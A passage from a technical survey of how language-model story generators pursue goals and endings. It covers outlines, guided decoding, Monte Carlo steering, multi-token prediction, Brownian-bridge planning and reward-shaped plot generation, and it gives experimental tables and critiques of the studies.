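These error counts are approximate. When Wan and Chen inserted pairs of consistent statements as a control, the judge still reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 25% of cases. No human readers took part.

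A story can lack an aim without contradicting itself, as the gardener story does. The study's closest measure of aim is the count of abandoned plot elements, such as a threat that comes to nothing. At 100,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna had 1.90 of these with the narrative state and 1.94 with summaries, on the same scale as the table, so listing the story's promises barely helped the model keep them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 1.18 to 0.85. The longest stories by both models ended with an average of about nine requirements still open. Some of these may be deliberate loose ends, or promises that the model kept but didn't remove from the list.

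### Whether the text follows the outline

Yang and colleagues tested whether DOC's stories followed their outlines. For each of the smallest events in the outline, a human judge checked whether it happened in the corresponding passage or the passages just before and after. The judges found 58.5% of the events, but only 37.8% when the controller was switched off. DOC usually followed the main points of an outline, so a reader could recognise the planned story even though many of its steps were missing.

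Not every missing event was the writer's fault, since some events in the outlines were too vague to identify in a story and others didn't fit what came before. Still, one missing event can undermine the solution of a detective story. If the outline has the inspector notice the clock in chapter two and the text leaves this out, the inspector's reasoning in the last chapter will depend on a clue that the reader never saw.

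OPT-175B, which wrote the DOC stories, dates from 2022, and current models follow instructions much better. Wan and Chen's experiment doesn't provide an updated figure, because their judge looked for contradictions within the story and did not check whether each planned event took place.

### The plan or the extra computation

A system with an outline also generates more text, and often discards and rewrites some of it, so better stories might come from the additional attempts. The Re3 experiments provide some evidence that these attempts are not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues removed the plan but still had the system generate several versions of each passage and choose the best. Judges found 46.7% of these stories coherent, compared with 63.3% for the full system. In a separate comparison, keeping the plan but removing the choice between versions also reduced coherence, to 42.3%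 from the full system's 56.0%, so both parts seem to matter. However, removing the plan also removed the character descriptions and summaries from the prompts, so the test does not isolate the outline. The systems compared also used different amounts of computation.

Yang and colleagues compared the full DOC system with a version that had only the short outline. The detailed outline made passages more faithful to the main points (64.7% against 41.2%). The difference in coherence (73.5% against 61.8%) was not statistically significant in this test of only 10 stories.

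The case for outlines is weaker with later models. *STORYTELLER* (2025) compares stories that GPT-4o wrote directly with stories it wrote through an updated version of DOC. With the score for direct writing set at 50, the outlined stories scored 50.9 overall, 49.7 for coherence and 60.4 for creativity. A different planning system, which used the same model and checked each planned event against a record of earlier ones, scored 89.4 overall. The size of these differences is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o was also the judge and the outlined stories were about seven times as long as the direct ones. But the results suggest that the design of the plan matters more than having one at all.

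Wan and Chen also included direct writing in their 10,000-word tests. Besides the two systems with fixed outlines, they tested StoryWriter, in which several language-model agents plan and write events, and DOME, which develops its outline as it writes and stores facts in a network of characters and relations. In the table, errors are per 10,000 words, and a model judge scored quality from 1 to 10.

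| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: errors | Quality | Cost per story | GPT-5.6 Luna: errors | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 9.3 | 8.7 | $0.02 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Fixed outline and summary | 9.2 | 8.9 | $0.19 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Fixed outline and narrative state | 6.4 | 9.0 | $0.17 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.4 | $0.07 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 4.9 | $0.76 | 11.4 | 7.0 |

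Using an outline and a summary with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost more than nine times as much as direct writing and barely changed the error rate. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method reduced errors but did not change the quality score. Outlines were more useful for controlling length. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote directly, only 21% of its first attempts came within 20% of the target length. Wan and Chen did not try direct writing for longer stories.

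Both models reason before they answer, so they may have outlined the story in their thinking even when asked to write it directly. If so, the comparison is between a plan the model makes for itself and one that a surrounding program makes it follow.

In *ConWriter* (August 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that loosely controlled planning or memory in the surrounding program helps models that struggle with direct writing but can interfere with models that already write consistently. They base this mainly on mixed results for DOME. For stories of at least 3,000 words, DOME reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate from 1.07 to 0.70 per 10,000 words, but raised Qwen3.5-Plus's from 0.17 to 0.85 and GPT-5.4-nano's from zero to 0.13.

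Each of these rates comes from only 20 stories. With DOME, the total number of errors rose from roughly one to six for Qwen3.5-Plus and from zero to one for GPT-5.4-nano. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, DOME reduced GPT-5.4-nano's error rate, even though GPT-5.4-nano was the most consistent of the three models. The study is therefore weak evidence that DOME harms strong models in particular.

Wan and Chen's results are better evidence that a poor planning system can do harm. DOME made the output of both their models much worse in quality and consistency, though they tested it on only 20 prompts and had to adapt its code. The decline was larger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash than for GPT-5.6 Luna, but Li and colleagues' explanation would predict the opposite if Luna is the stronger writer.

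Li and colleagues' remedy is ConWriter, a system that controls the writing more strictly. It writes one scene at a time, and for each it lists what must be true beforehand, what must change and what must not happen, much as a symbolic planner does for an action. It checks the draft against this list, repairs the sentences that violate it, and adds the scene to its memory only if it passes. ConWriter matched or improved on direct writing for all three models at every length. Removing the structured check but keeping the memory raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate at 3,000 words from 0.13 to 0.68.

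This control takes a lot of computation. The next table gives the average number of tokens processed per story in five continuation tasks. The direct and ConWriter stories were about 15,000 to 19,000 words long, and the DOME stories about 12,000.

| Model | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 376,000 | 182,000 | 1,159,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63,000 | 90,000 | 496,000 |
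| GPT-5.4-nano | 39,000 | 54,000 | 509,000 |

With Qwen3.5-Plus, ConWriter used about three times as many tokens as direct writing, and with GPT-5.4-nano it used 13 times as many. With that many tokens, Li and colleagues could have had GPT-5.4-nano write a dozen stories directly and kept the most consistent one. They did not test this, so the gain could come partly from the additional computation.

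More checking did not always help a capable model. With GPT-5, ConWriter reduced errors in 3,000-word stories but could not reliably finish stories of 6,000 or 12,000 words. After repeated corrections, the model sometimes failed to fix the errors, or fixed them but missed the required length.

### Which signs of a goal an outline provides

An outline helps a story reach a set ending if the outline itself reaches it. Ye and colleagues guarantee that the outline does so by starting from the ending. In other systems, the story's ending depends on whether the model writes an outline that reaches it, and then on whether the last chapter follows that outline.

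Changing the outline also changes the text. Yang and colleagues let people edit the plans for DOC and Re3 for up to 15 minutes, then asked them which system's passages better followed their intentions. The participants chose DOC 80.0% of the time and Re3 17.3%. This is good evidence that a person can steer a story through a detailed outline, but it does not show that the rest of the story changes to suit a new ending. In the gardener story, changing the culprit in the outline would leave the boot, letter and clock as they are.

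Whoever writes the outline, whether a person or a language model, therefore decides if earlier events prepare the ending. A model can follow an outline perfectly and still produce the gardener story if the outline includes a stopped clock in chapter one and an unrelated confession in chapter ten. Working backwards from the ending is the only method described here that adds events specifically to prepare for it.

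An outline can also bring a story back to its planned plot after the text strays. In one Re3 story, the outline begins with a student, Shannon, travelling to the 19th century, where she meets a man called Jaxon. The text instead opens with Shannon late to meet a friend in the present, and introduces Jaxon as the friend's partner. Later, Jaxon asks Shannon what she means by being from the future, and the story ends with her vanishing from the 19th century. The story returned to the plot because the program kept putting the current outline point into the prompt.

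Recovering from a lost step is harder. Suppose NSTAgent is writing the nephew story, and in chapter six the cook admits winding the clock on Monday. The model can record this as a past event, but the fixed outline still requires the inspector to expose the nephew with the stopped clock. The model would have to invent another flaw in the alibi while writing the remaining chapters, because the system has no step for revising the outline.

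## Making each word depend on what should come later

An outline affects a story only as extra text in the prompt, and a language model may not follow it. A more direct method makes the probability of each word depend on the goal. A program can adjust these probabilities while the model writes, favouring words that make reaching the goal more likely. Developers can also train the model to predict more of the upcoming text than just the next token.

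### The rule for choosing the next word

Suppose we want a detective story to end with the inspector catching the nephew in a lie about the hall clock. A language model gives P(next word | text), the probability of each next word with no goal set. We need P(next word | text, goal), the probability of each next word among the continuations that reach the goal.

There are two ways to write the chance that a particular word comes next and the story then reaches the goal. It equals P(next word | text) × P(goal | text plus that word), and it also equals P(goal | text) × P(next word | text, goal). Setting these equal and dividing by P(goal | text) gives a form of Bayes' rule. Since P(goal | text) is the same for every candidate word, we can leave it out and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

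P(next word | text, goal) ∝ P(next word | text) × P(goal | text plus that word)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Say the story begins "The clock in the hall had" and there are only two candidates for the next word:

| Next word | Probability with no goal | Chance of the goal after this word | Product | Probability given the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chimed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
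| stopped | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Before the word is chosen, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.25, the sum of the products. Dividing each product by 0.25 gives the last column. "Stopped" becomes more likely than "chimed" because of a scene many pages later.

If a program knew the exact chances and applied the rule at every word, it would produce the same stories, in the same proportions, as an editor who let the model write freely and threw away every story that missed the goal. The program would be faster because it would need only one attempt, while the editor would need 10,000 on average if one story in 10,000 reached the goal.

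The comparison with the editor also shows a limit of the rule. If the goal is only that the inspector arrests the nephew, and most of the model's stories with that ending reach it through a sudden confession, most of the guided stories will too. Anyone who wants the story to include clues has to make them part of the goal.

### Estimating the chance of success

Calculating P(goal | text plus that word) exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation. Three systems from 2019 to 2021 estimate it, or something close to it, in different ways.

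PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a small classifier that scores the language model's internal activations for a desired property, such as a topic. Before each word, the program nudges the activations in the direction that raises this score, based only on the immediate next step, and the model predicts the word from the altered activations.

GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) uses a second language model trained to write texts with different labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". It compares how probable the text would be under each label and uses Bayes' rule to turn this comparison into a probability for the label. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, note that any language model conditioned on an attribute can serve as a classifier in this way.

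In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a wanted property. They labeled finished texts by whether they had the property, then cut each one off at every possible point. Every fragment kept the label of the finished text, even if the property appeared only after the cut. At each step of generation, FUDGE takes the language model's 200 most probable next tokens and multiplies the probability of each by the classifier's estimate, as in the rule above.

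In one of their tests, the system got the first line of a rhyming couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write the second. The new line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first line, and finish a sentence. They trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million texts written by GPT-2. These texts contained almost no correct couplets, but each of the three properties was common enough for a classifier to learn.

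FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. PPLM and unguided GPT-2 failed every time. The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, because it rejected loose rhymes and old pronunciations. FUDGE also lowered an automatic score for grammar, from 0.52 for unguided GPT-2 to 0.44.

In one couplet, FUDGE had to end the second line with a rhyme for "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but the rhyme would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. Choosing a word to prepare for a later one is one of the signs of goal-directedness, though here the later word was only two syllables ahead.

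### Style and goals in the same formula

The rule works for any property of a finished text, including properties of style. Gârbacea and Mei class topic, sentiment, politeness and the absence of toxicity as constraints on the meaning of the output. A text can satisfy these constraints sentence by sentence. Each sentence of a polite letter can be polite without preparing for any other, so a politeness classifier mostly has to judge what the letter already says. The nephew's exposure happens only once, so a classifier for it has to predict whether it will happen from what the story has established about him and the clock.

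Yang and Klein's experiments included both kinds of control. In one experiment, which controlled style, FUDGE made translations of Spanish conversations more formal, raising the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. Their topic experiment falls in between, because they represented a topic as a list of words and trained the classifier to predict whether each word would appear later. Given the topic of space, FUDGE wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list but "Earth" was, and introducing the ship made it natural to mention Earth.

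The same experiment included a method with no foresight, which gave every word on the list a fixed bonus and often repeated those words over and over. Yang and Klein measured success by counting how many different words from a second, hidden list of related words appeared in each text. The average was 0.59 for FUDGE, 0.48 for PPLM, 0.22 for unguided GPT-2 and 0.14 for the fixed bonus. In a direct comparison, human raters found 75% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 49% of the fixed-bonus texts. They rated fluency at 4.21 out of 5 for FUDGE and 2.50 for the fixed bonus. Predicting where a word would lead worked better than rewarding the wanted words themselves, even when the goal was a topic.

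These texts were only 80 tokens long, and forecasting is much harder over the length of a novel. If a stopped clock in the opening sentence raises the chance of the nephew's exposure from 2.0% to 2.1%, the rule should make "stopped" slightly more likely. A classifier whose estimates are off by half a percentage point could easily make the word less likely instead.

### Keeping several drafts

A program that checks only the next word can also lead the text into a dead end. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. A program that simply blocks every token that would break the rule still allows "mortg", the first five letters of "mortgage". One attempt reached "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and had no sensible way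 to continue, because the rest of the word was blocked.

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo steering, writes several drafts at once and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** Add a token to each draft, drawn from the model's predictions after blocking forbidden tokens.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each draft's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. A low total means that the draft could continue only in ways the model considers unlikely.
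3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of drafts at random in proportion to their weights, so that promising drafts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped.

Suppose that after "mortg" the model gives 99% of its probability to "age", which the program has to block. The draft's weight is then multiplied by 0.01. If another draft has 90% of its probability on permitted tokens, its weight is multiplied by 0.9. If the two drafts had equal weights before this step, the second is now 90 times as likely to be copied. One text the method produced begins "it will buy $100B in debt per month" and continues in short words.

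Another approach is to search for the single most probable text that obeys the rule. Lew and colleagues found that a thorough search returned "The Fed says no". A one-word ending such as "no" was unlikely, but any particular long ending was even less likely, because the total probability of long endings is divided among a vast number of possible texts. Randomly drawing texts that obey the rule, in proportion to their probability, avoids this bias toward short texts.

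Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that choosing one word at a time would give exactly the right results if the program could score each unfinished text by its expected score when finished. For a goal that a text either reaches or misses, that expected score is P(goal | text plus that word). They could not calculate it, so they used cruder scores and corrected for them with several drafts.

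Their version also allows slower checks at intervals, such as running the finished lines of a computer program to see whether they cause an error. The result of each check changes the draft's weight. They tested it with ten drafts on four tasks:

| Task | Model alone | Blocking forbidden tokens | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formal goal for a planning problem | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
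| Designing a drug-like molecule | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Writing data-science code | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
| Writing a database query | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

The molecule score measures how drug-like the results are, and the others measure accuracy. Much of the improvement came from the slower checks, which gave the system information that the model alone did not have. In the planning problems, for example, the program simulated a correct plan and checked whether the result matched the goal written so far. With a tenth as many drafts, the full method did at least as well on three of the four tasks as a version that never resampled and applied its weights only to finished texts.

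Neither study involved steering a story towards an ending. The method depends on early signs of success or failure, and a half-written story may have few. If no check after five chapters can show whether the nephew's lie will come out, all the drafts keep similar weights, and the program ends up choosing between finished stories, as the editor did. A story system would need something like a list of clues still to plant, so that it could drop a draft that had left one out.

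In all these methods, the goal is in the classifier or the checks, so a well-organised text is evidence about the whole system and not about the language model alone.

### How training can discourage looking ahead

Language models might learn to look ahead without such help. Working out what a stopped clock could later prove, for example, would help a model predict that a detective story will open with one. But *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that the usual way of training can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

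Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model may never learn a good plan. They distinguish this from the more familiar argument that errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. But that model may have learned a good plan and only slip while carrying it out, in which case a program that checks and backtracks could help.

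Their concern comes from teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct text before it, whatever the model itself would have written. To show the problem, they designed a path-finding task. Several separate paths lead out from a start point, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. For example:

- The paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→1→5.
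- The prompt lists the individual steps in random order, such as 1→5, 7→3, 8→1 and so on.
- The start is 7 and the goal is 5, so the correct answer is 7, 8, 1, 5.

The choice between 3 and 8 is difficult, and the easiest way to make it is to work backwards from the goal, from 5 to 1 and from 1 to 8. The rest is easy during training, because the model is given 7 and 8 and can find the next number by looking up the only step that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

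Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later numbers no longer trains it to work backwards. Only the first number still requires this, and it is hard to learn from alone. The model gets that number right only if it traces every step correctly, so a partly correct method barely improves its prediction.

They trained three kinds of model on 200,000 examples for each type of graph. The table gives the results for the largest, GPT-2 Large. In the reversed version, the model wrote the path from the goal to the start. In the "teacherless" version, meaningless placeholders replaced the correct earlier numbers, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt.

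| Paths | Path length | Guessing | Standard training | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the models did no better than picking a path at random, even though the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 95.9% of the time on graphs with up to ten paths, whether or not it led to the goal. This is strong evidence that they had learned the shortcut. Results from the reversed version show that the models could learn the backward method when the writing order made it easy.

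The teacherless results support the same explanation, since removing the correct earlier numbers let GPT-2 Large solve three of these five graph types. Trained this way, the model learned the later numbers on the path before the earlier ones, as if working back from the goal. But the two smaller models failed on almost every graph, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that teacherless training did not work consistently.

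Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could cause the same problem. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, fails to stop him, and later reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. A writer must decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation, so it may learn to explain strange events without learning to set them up. It would then invent twists at random and force a resolution. In the nephew story, the model could learn to use a stopped clock already in the text, but not to stop the clock so that it can be used later.

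They did not test this conjecture, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their largest model dates from 2019. Learning should also be easier with stories than with the path-finding task. The numbers on a path are arbitrary, so the first step gives no clue to the goal, whereas a story's opening usually gives some clue to its genre, tone and likely ending.

There is also direct evidence that ordinary training teaches models something about later text. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that standard language models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and uses a small amount of additional training to make them predict several tokens at once. This doesn't show that the models plan, because many later tokens are easy to guess. A model about to write "once upon" doesn't need an aim to predict "a time".

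A model can also avoid the problem by first writing a plan, either as an outline or in a reasoning model's thinking. This changes the order of the decisions, much as reversing the path-finding task does. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a model that writes a story without a written plan.

### Training models to predict further ahead

One remedy is to make the model predict several future tokens during training. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle and colleagues added extra output layers, so that from the same text one layer predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. Standard training minimises −log P(next token | text), which is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Multi-token prediction minimises the sum

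−log P(x1 | text) − log P(x2 | text) − … − log P(xk | text)

where x1 is the next token and xk is the token k places ahead. The model has to predict x2 without seeing x1. In the path-finding example, it would have to predict 1 before seeing 8, which takes more than one look-up. The extra layers are needed only for training, and the model can still write one token at a time.

For ordinary language, the measured gains were small. Models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored slightly higher on summarising when they had learned to predict two or four tokens at once. On multiple-choice questions, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Even so, large systems including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 have used multi-token prediction.

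A few tokens also cover very little of a story. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to predict a summary of a longer stretch of future text. They tried two kinds of summary. The simpler one lists which tokens will appear, without their order. The other consists of the internal activations of a second language model, which reads the later text backwards. The main model learns to predict these activations from the earlier text.

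Predicting the list of future tokens gave perfect accuracy on path-finding tasks with two paths. Standard training and multi-token prediction with one extra token both failed, and even four extra tokens were not enough for the longer paths. But a complete list can include much irrelevant material. When the researchers joined more than six unrelated sequences, the list stopped helping, while the learned summaries still sped up training.

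They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text and code. The table gives percentages of correct answers. A mathematics or programming problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easier | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Science questions, harder | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
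| School mathematics | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| Basic programming | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Programming, stricter tests | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The learned summaries gave the best or joint best result on every test except school mathematics, although their lead over standard training in competition mathematics was within the margin of error. With 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction did better than the learned summaries on four of the six tests. Training the backward-reading model roughly doubled the computation. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when developers are running out of text but not computing power. They did not compare their method with a standard model trained with twice the computation.

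Looking further ahead did not always help. When the list of future tokens covered 100 tokens instead of 12, the school mathematics score rose from 69.9 to 71.4, but the score on the easier science questions fell from 73.7 to 66.2.

Although the paper names creative writing as a weakness of standard training, none of these tests involves a story. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes such methods as ways to learn more from each step of training, and a model could improve at mathematics for that reason without getting better at preparing an ending. The results at scale are good evidence that predicting later text can improve a model, but they don't test Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about stories.

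### Writing along a path with fixed ends

*Language modeling via stochastic processes* (Wang, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) gave a model a destination as well as a view of what should come later. Its system, Time Control, represents each sentence as a point in an abstract space and a document as a path through that space. The paper compares text without a goal to Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle in a fluid. If both ends of the path are fixed, the motion becomes a Brownian bridge, which must reach its end point at a set time.

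For a path that starts at z0 and reaches zT after T steps, the position zt at step t follows a normal distribution (a bell curve):

zt ~ N((1 − t/T) z0 + (t/T) zT, t(T − t)/T)

The first expression in the brackets is the average position, which moves in a straight line from start to end. The second is the variance, a measure of how far the path may stray from that line. If a ten-step path goes from 0 to 10, its average position after two steps is 2, with a variance of 1.6. Halfway, the average is 5 and the variance reaches its maximum of 2.5. After nine steps, the average is 9 and the variance has fallen to 0.9, because only one step remains to reach 10.

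The system works in three stages:

1. It learns where to place sentences. Given three sentences in order from one document, it moves the middle one towards the position that the formula predicts from the other two, and moves sentences from other documents away from it.
2. It fine-tunes GPT-2 to write each sentence from the preceding text and that sentence's point.
3. To write a new document, it picks a start and an end, draws a random path between them, and has GPT-2 write a sentence for each point.

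The original paper presented this as goal-directed writing, but a review of the code after publication found that the program had repeated the starting point for every sentence and had not used the end point when writing. The corrected paper compares that accidental version with one that follows the path.

In one test, the researchers made the models keep writing past the point where a document would normally end. They measured how far the lengths of the document's parts, such as each speaker's turns, differed from the usual lengths. Lower percentages are better. Both versions of Time Control in the table use a 32-dimensional space.

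| Type of text | GPT-2 | Following the path | Repeating the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about restaurants | 81.7% | 33.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversations about cinema tickets | 108.5% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| How-to articles | 10.6% | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Both versions did much better than ordinary GPT-2 on conversations, but the version without a destination did best. The margins of error for the cinema conversations are wide, so the difference there is uncertain. No method was consistently ahead in a test of whether the parts came in the right order. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training itself may make the writing more regular. If so, the improvement does not come from heading towards an end point, and well-structured text is not enough to infer that a model has a goal.

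The end points were also very loose goals. When the system had no set ending to aim for, it drew one at random from a distribution fitted to typical last sentences. That might help an article end the way articles usually do, but it could not determine who committed the crime in a detective story.

*Dialogue Planning via Brownian Bridge Stochastic Process for Goal-directed Proactive Dialogue* (2023) describes a system that places a conversation's specific target at the end of a path, predicts how many steps it will take to get there, and draws a path of that length. The system then turns the path into an explicit plan for the conversation, so the target affects the final wording through something much like an outline.

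## Training story generators with rewards

A classifier or a set of checks can steer a language model from outside while it writes, whereas reinforcement learning can change the model itself. To use reinforcement learning, researchers first have to decide what to score. In a conversation, the other person's reply can supply the reward, but a story gets no reply, so researchers have to calculate a reward from text.

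If a model is rewarded only for reaching the right ending, and does so once in 10,000 attempts, it learns almost nothing from the other 9,999. The reward for the successful story also doesn't show which sentences helped. Early systems therefore used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. Later systems dropped the fixed ending and rewarded plans or chapters.

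### Rewarding steps towards an ending

In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write plots that end with a chosen kind of event, such as a marriage. The model wrote events instead of sentences. Each event had a verb, its subject and object, and one other noun, with broad categories in place of specific words. A plot succeeded if its last event contained any verb from a chosen class of verbs with related meanings. The training plots came from film summaries that resembled soap operas.

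The reward relies on the fact that some verbs tend to appear shortly before others. In these plots, people often meet not long before they fall in love, whereas departures tend to be further away. The researchers calculated a fixed reward for each verb v in advance:

R(v) = α × log Σ(story length − distance from v to the goal) × log(uses of v before the goal / all uses of v)

The sum covers every training story in which v comes before the goal, and α is a scaling constant. In a ten-event story, a meeting at a distance of two from the wedding adds 8 to the sum, and a departure at a distance of seven adds 3. The last part is meant to favour verbs that regularly come before the goal over verbs that did so once or twice by chance. Because the logarithm of a fraction is never positive, the printed formula counts either closeness or frequency in the wrong direction, whichever sign α has. The program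 may have used a different formula.

A model could still get its reward by jumping straight to the wedding. To discourage this, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs into clusters by reward. During training, they let the model choose its next verb only from the next cluster toward the goal.

The researchers tested two goals, falling in love and getting married. The trained model reached them in 93.82% of plots on average, compared with 37.72% before reward training. Without the clusters, reward training lowered the rate to 19.94%, so forcing the verbs into order accounted for much of the success. The model trained with clusters wrote shorter plots, with about five events instead of seven. The researchers taught people to rewrite the events as sentences, and human judges found the order of events more plausible in this model's plots than in the original model's.

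### Choosing among candidate sentences

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-2, which writes readable sentences. They counted any sentence containing a verb from a chosen class as reaching the goal. The "discover" class has thirteen verbs, including "find", "guess" and "solve", and the "admire" class includes "love".

They kept most of the reward formula but counted stories that contained both verbs, apparently without requiring the goal verb to come second. A verb that usually follows a discovery could therefore count as a step towards one.

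Tambwekar and colleagues could swap the verb in an event, but swapping the verb in a finished sentence often produces nonsense. Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead had GPT-2 write candidate sentences during training. A sentence received the full reward if its verb stayed in the current cluster or moved one cluster closer to the goal, less if the verb skipped ahead, and nothing if the verb moved away.

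Their second system left GPT-2's predictions alone and trained a separate network to choose among its sentences. It builds a story as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes 25 candidates for the next sentence, and the program discards any that are incomplete or have no verb.
2. The network receives a graph of the story world, made of facts such as "inspector – examines – clock" that another program has extracted from the story so far. It estimates the value of each candidate in that world.
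3. The program looks for candidates that move to the next cluster towards the goal. If there are none, it falls back on the candidate with the highest estimated reward.
4. It adds the chosen sentence to the story, updates the graph and repeats the process until a goal verb appears or it has added 15 sentences.

The network learns its estimates by comparing them with a target:

target = reward for this sentence + 0.99 × highest estimated value of the next sentence

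The researchers started each system from the same 472 opening sentences. Lengths in the table are average numbers of sentences, including the opening.

| System | "Admire": success | Length | "Discover": success | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 16.74% | 15.0 | 18.86% | 15.3 |
| Reward-tuned GPT-2 | 41.95% | 8.7 | 33.47% | 9.7 |
| Choosing among 25, without the graph | 72.25% | 4.5 | 96.19% | 4.6 |
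| Choosing among 25, with the graph | 91.74% | 4.8 | 98.09% | 4.7 |
| Graph and reward-tuned GPT-2 together | 94.70% | 5.1 | 98.73% | 4.4 |

They then asked 64 people to compare pairs of stories. The next table gives the percentage who preferred each system, in the order the systems are named. The remaining answers were ties.

| Comparison | Grammar | Avoiding repetition | Plausible order | Sentences fit together |
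|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tuned or plain, "admire" | 6 to 39 | 35 to 19 | 19 to 32 | 16 to 39 |
| Reward-tuned or plain, "discover" | 16 to 52 | 63 to 26 | 23 to 48 | 16 to 55 |
| Graph-guided or plain, "admire" | 58 to 13 | 29 to 26 | 61 to 19 | 61 to 19 |
| Graph-guided or plain, "discover" | 72 to 9 | 34 to 9 | 45 to 23 | 50 to 13 |

Reward training more than doubled GPT-2's success rate for the goal "admire", but readers preferred the plain model on everything except repetition. The reward-tuned model tended to introduce characters at random. Combining reward training with the graph gave the highest success rates, yet readers preferred the graph-guided system without reward training on all four questions, for both goals.

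Each comparison had only about 32 answers, so some of the smaller differences reflect the choices of just a few people. The paper marks every result as statistically significant, even a tie in which each system won 29.03% of the answers, so these marks are unreliable.

### What a 90% success rate shows

The success rate was above 90%, far higher than the plain model's, but this isn't strong evidence that the program was pursuing a goal. A story counted as a success if it contained a goal verb, so "The inspector found his umbrella" would count for "discover". The program also stopped as soon as a goal verb appeared, so the sentence containing that verb always became the ending.

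A simple program could have done just as well as the graph-guided system by choosing a sentence with "admire" whenever one appeared among the candidates, and otherwise choosing at random. Plain GPT-2 reached "admire" in 16.74% of its stories, with up to 15 new sentences in each. If every sentence had the same chance of containing the verb, that chance was about 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of 25 candidates contained it was about 26%. The simple program would then succeed in about 99% of stories. Its successful stories would average just under five sentences, almost the same as the graph-guided system's.

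This calculation is rough, and the graph-guided system did not simply follow that rule, because it was designed to approach the goal one cluster at a time. Still, the calculation means the success rate and story length alone are not evidence of anything beyond selection. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test plain GPT-2 with 25 candidates and a simple rule for choosing among them. Their closest comparison is the network without the graph, which was only two percentage points behind on "discover". On "admire" it was 19 points behind, so the graph did affect how that system chose.

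The readers' preference for the graph-guided stories is better evidence that the system did more than find a verb. But those stories were much shorter than the plain model's, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 strayed further from the topic as a story went on, so some of the improvement in plausibility may come from the stories being shorter.

### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

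In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) rewarded a model for writing plans that made a real author's next chapter easier to predict. They assumed that such plans would also help a model write better chapters of its own. They did not specify an ending.
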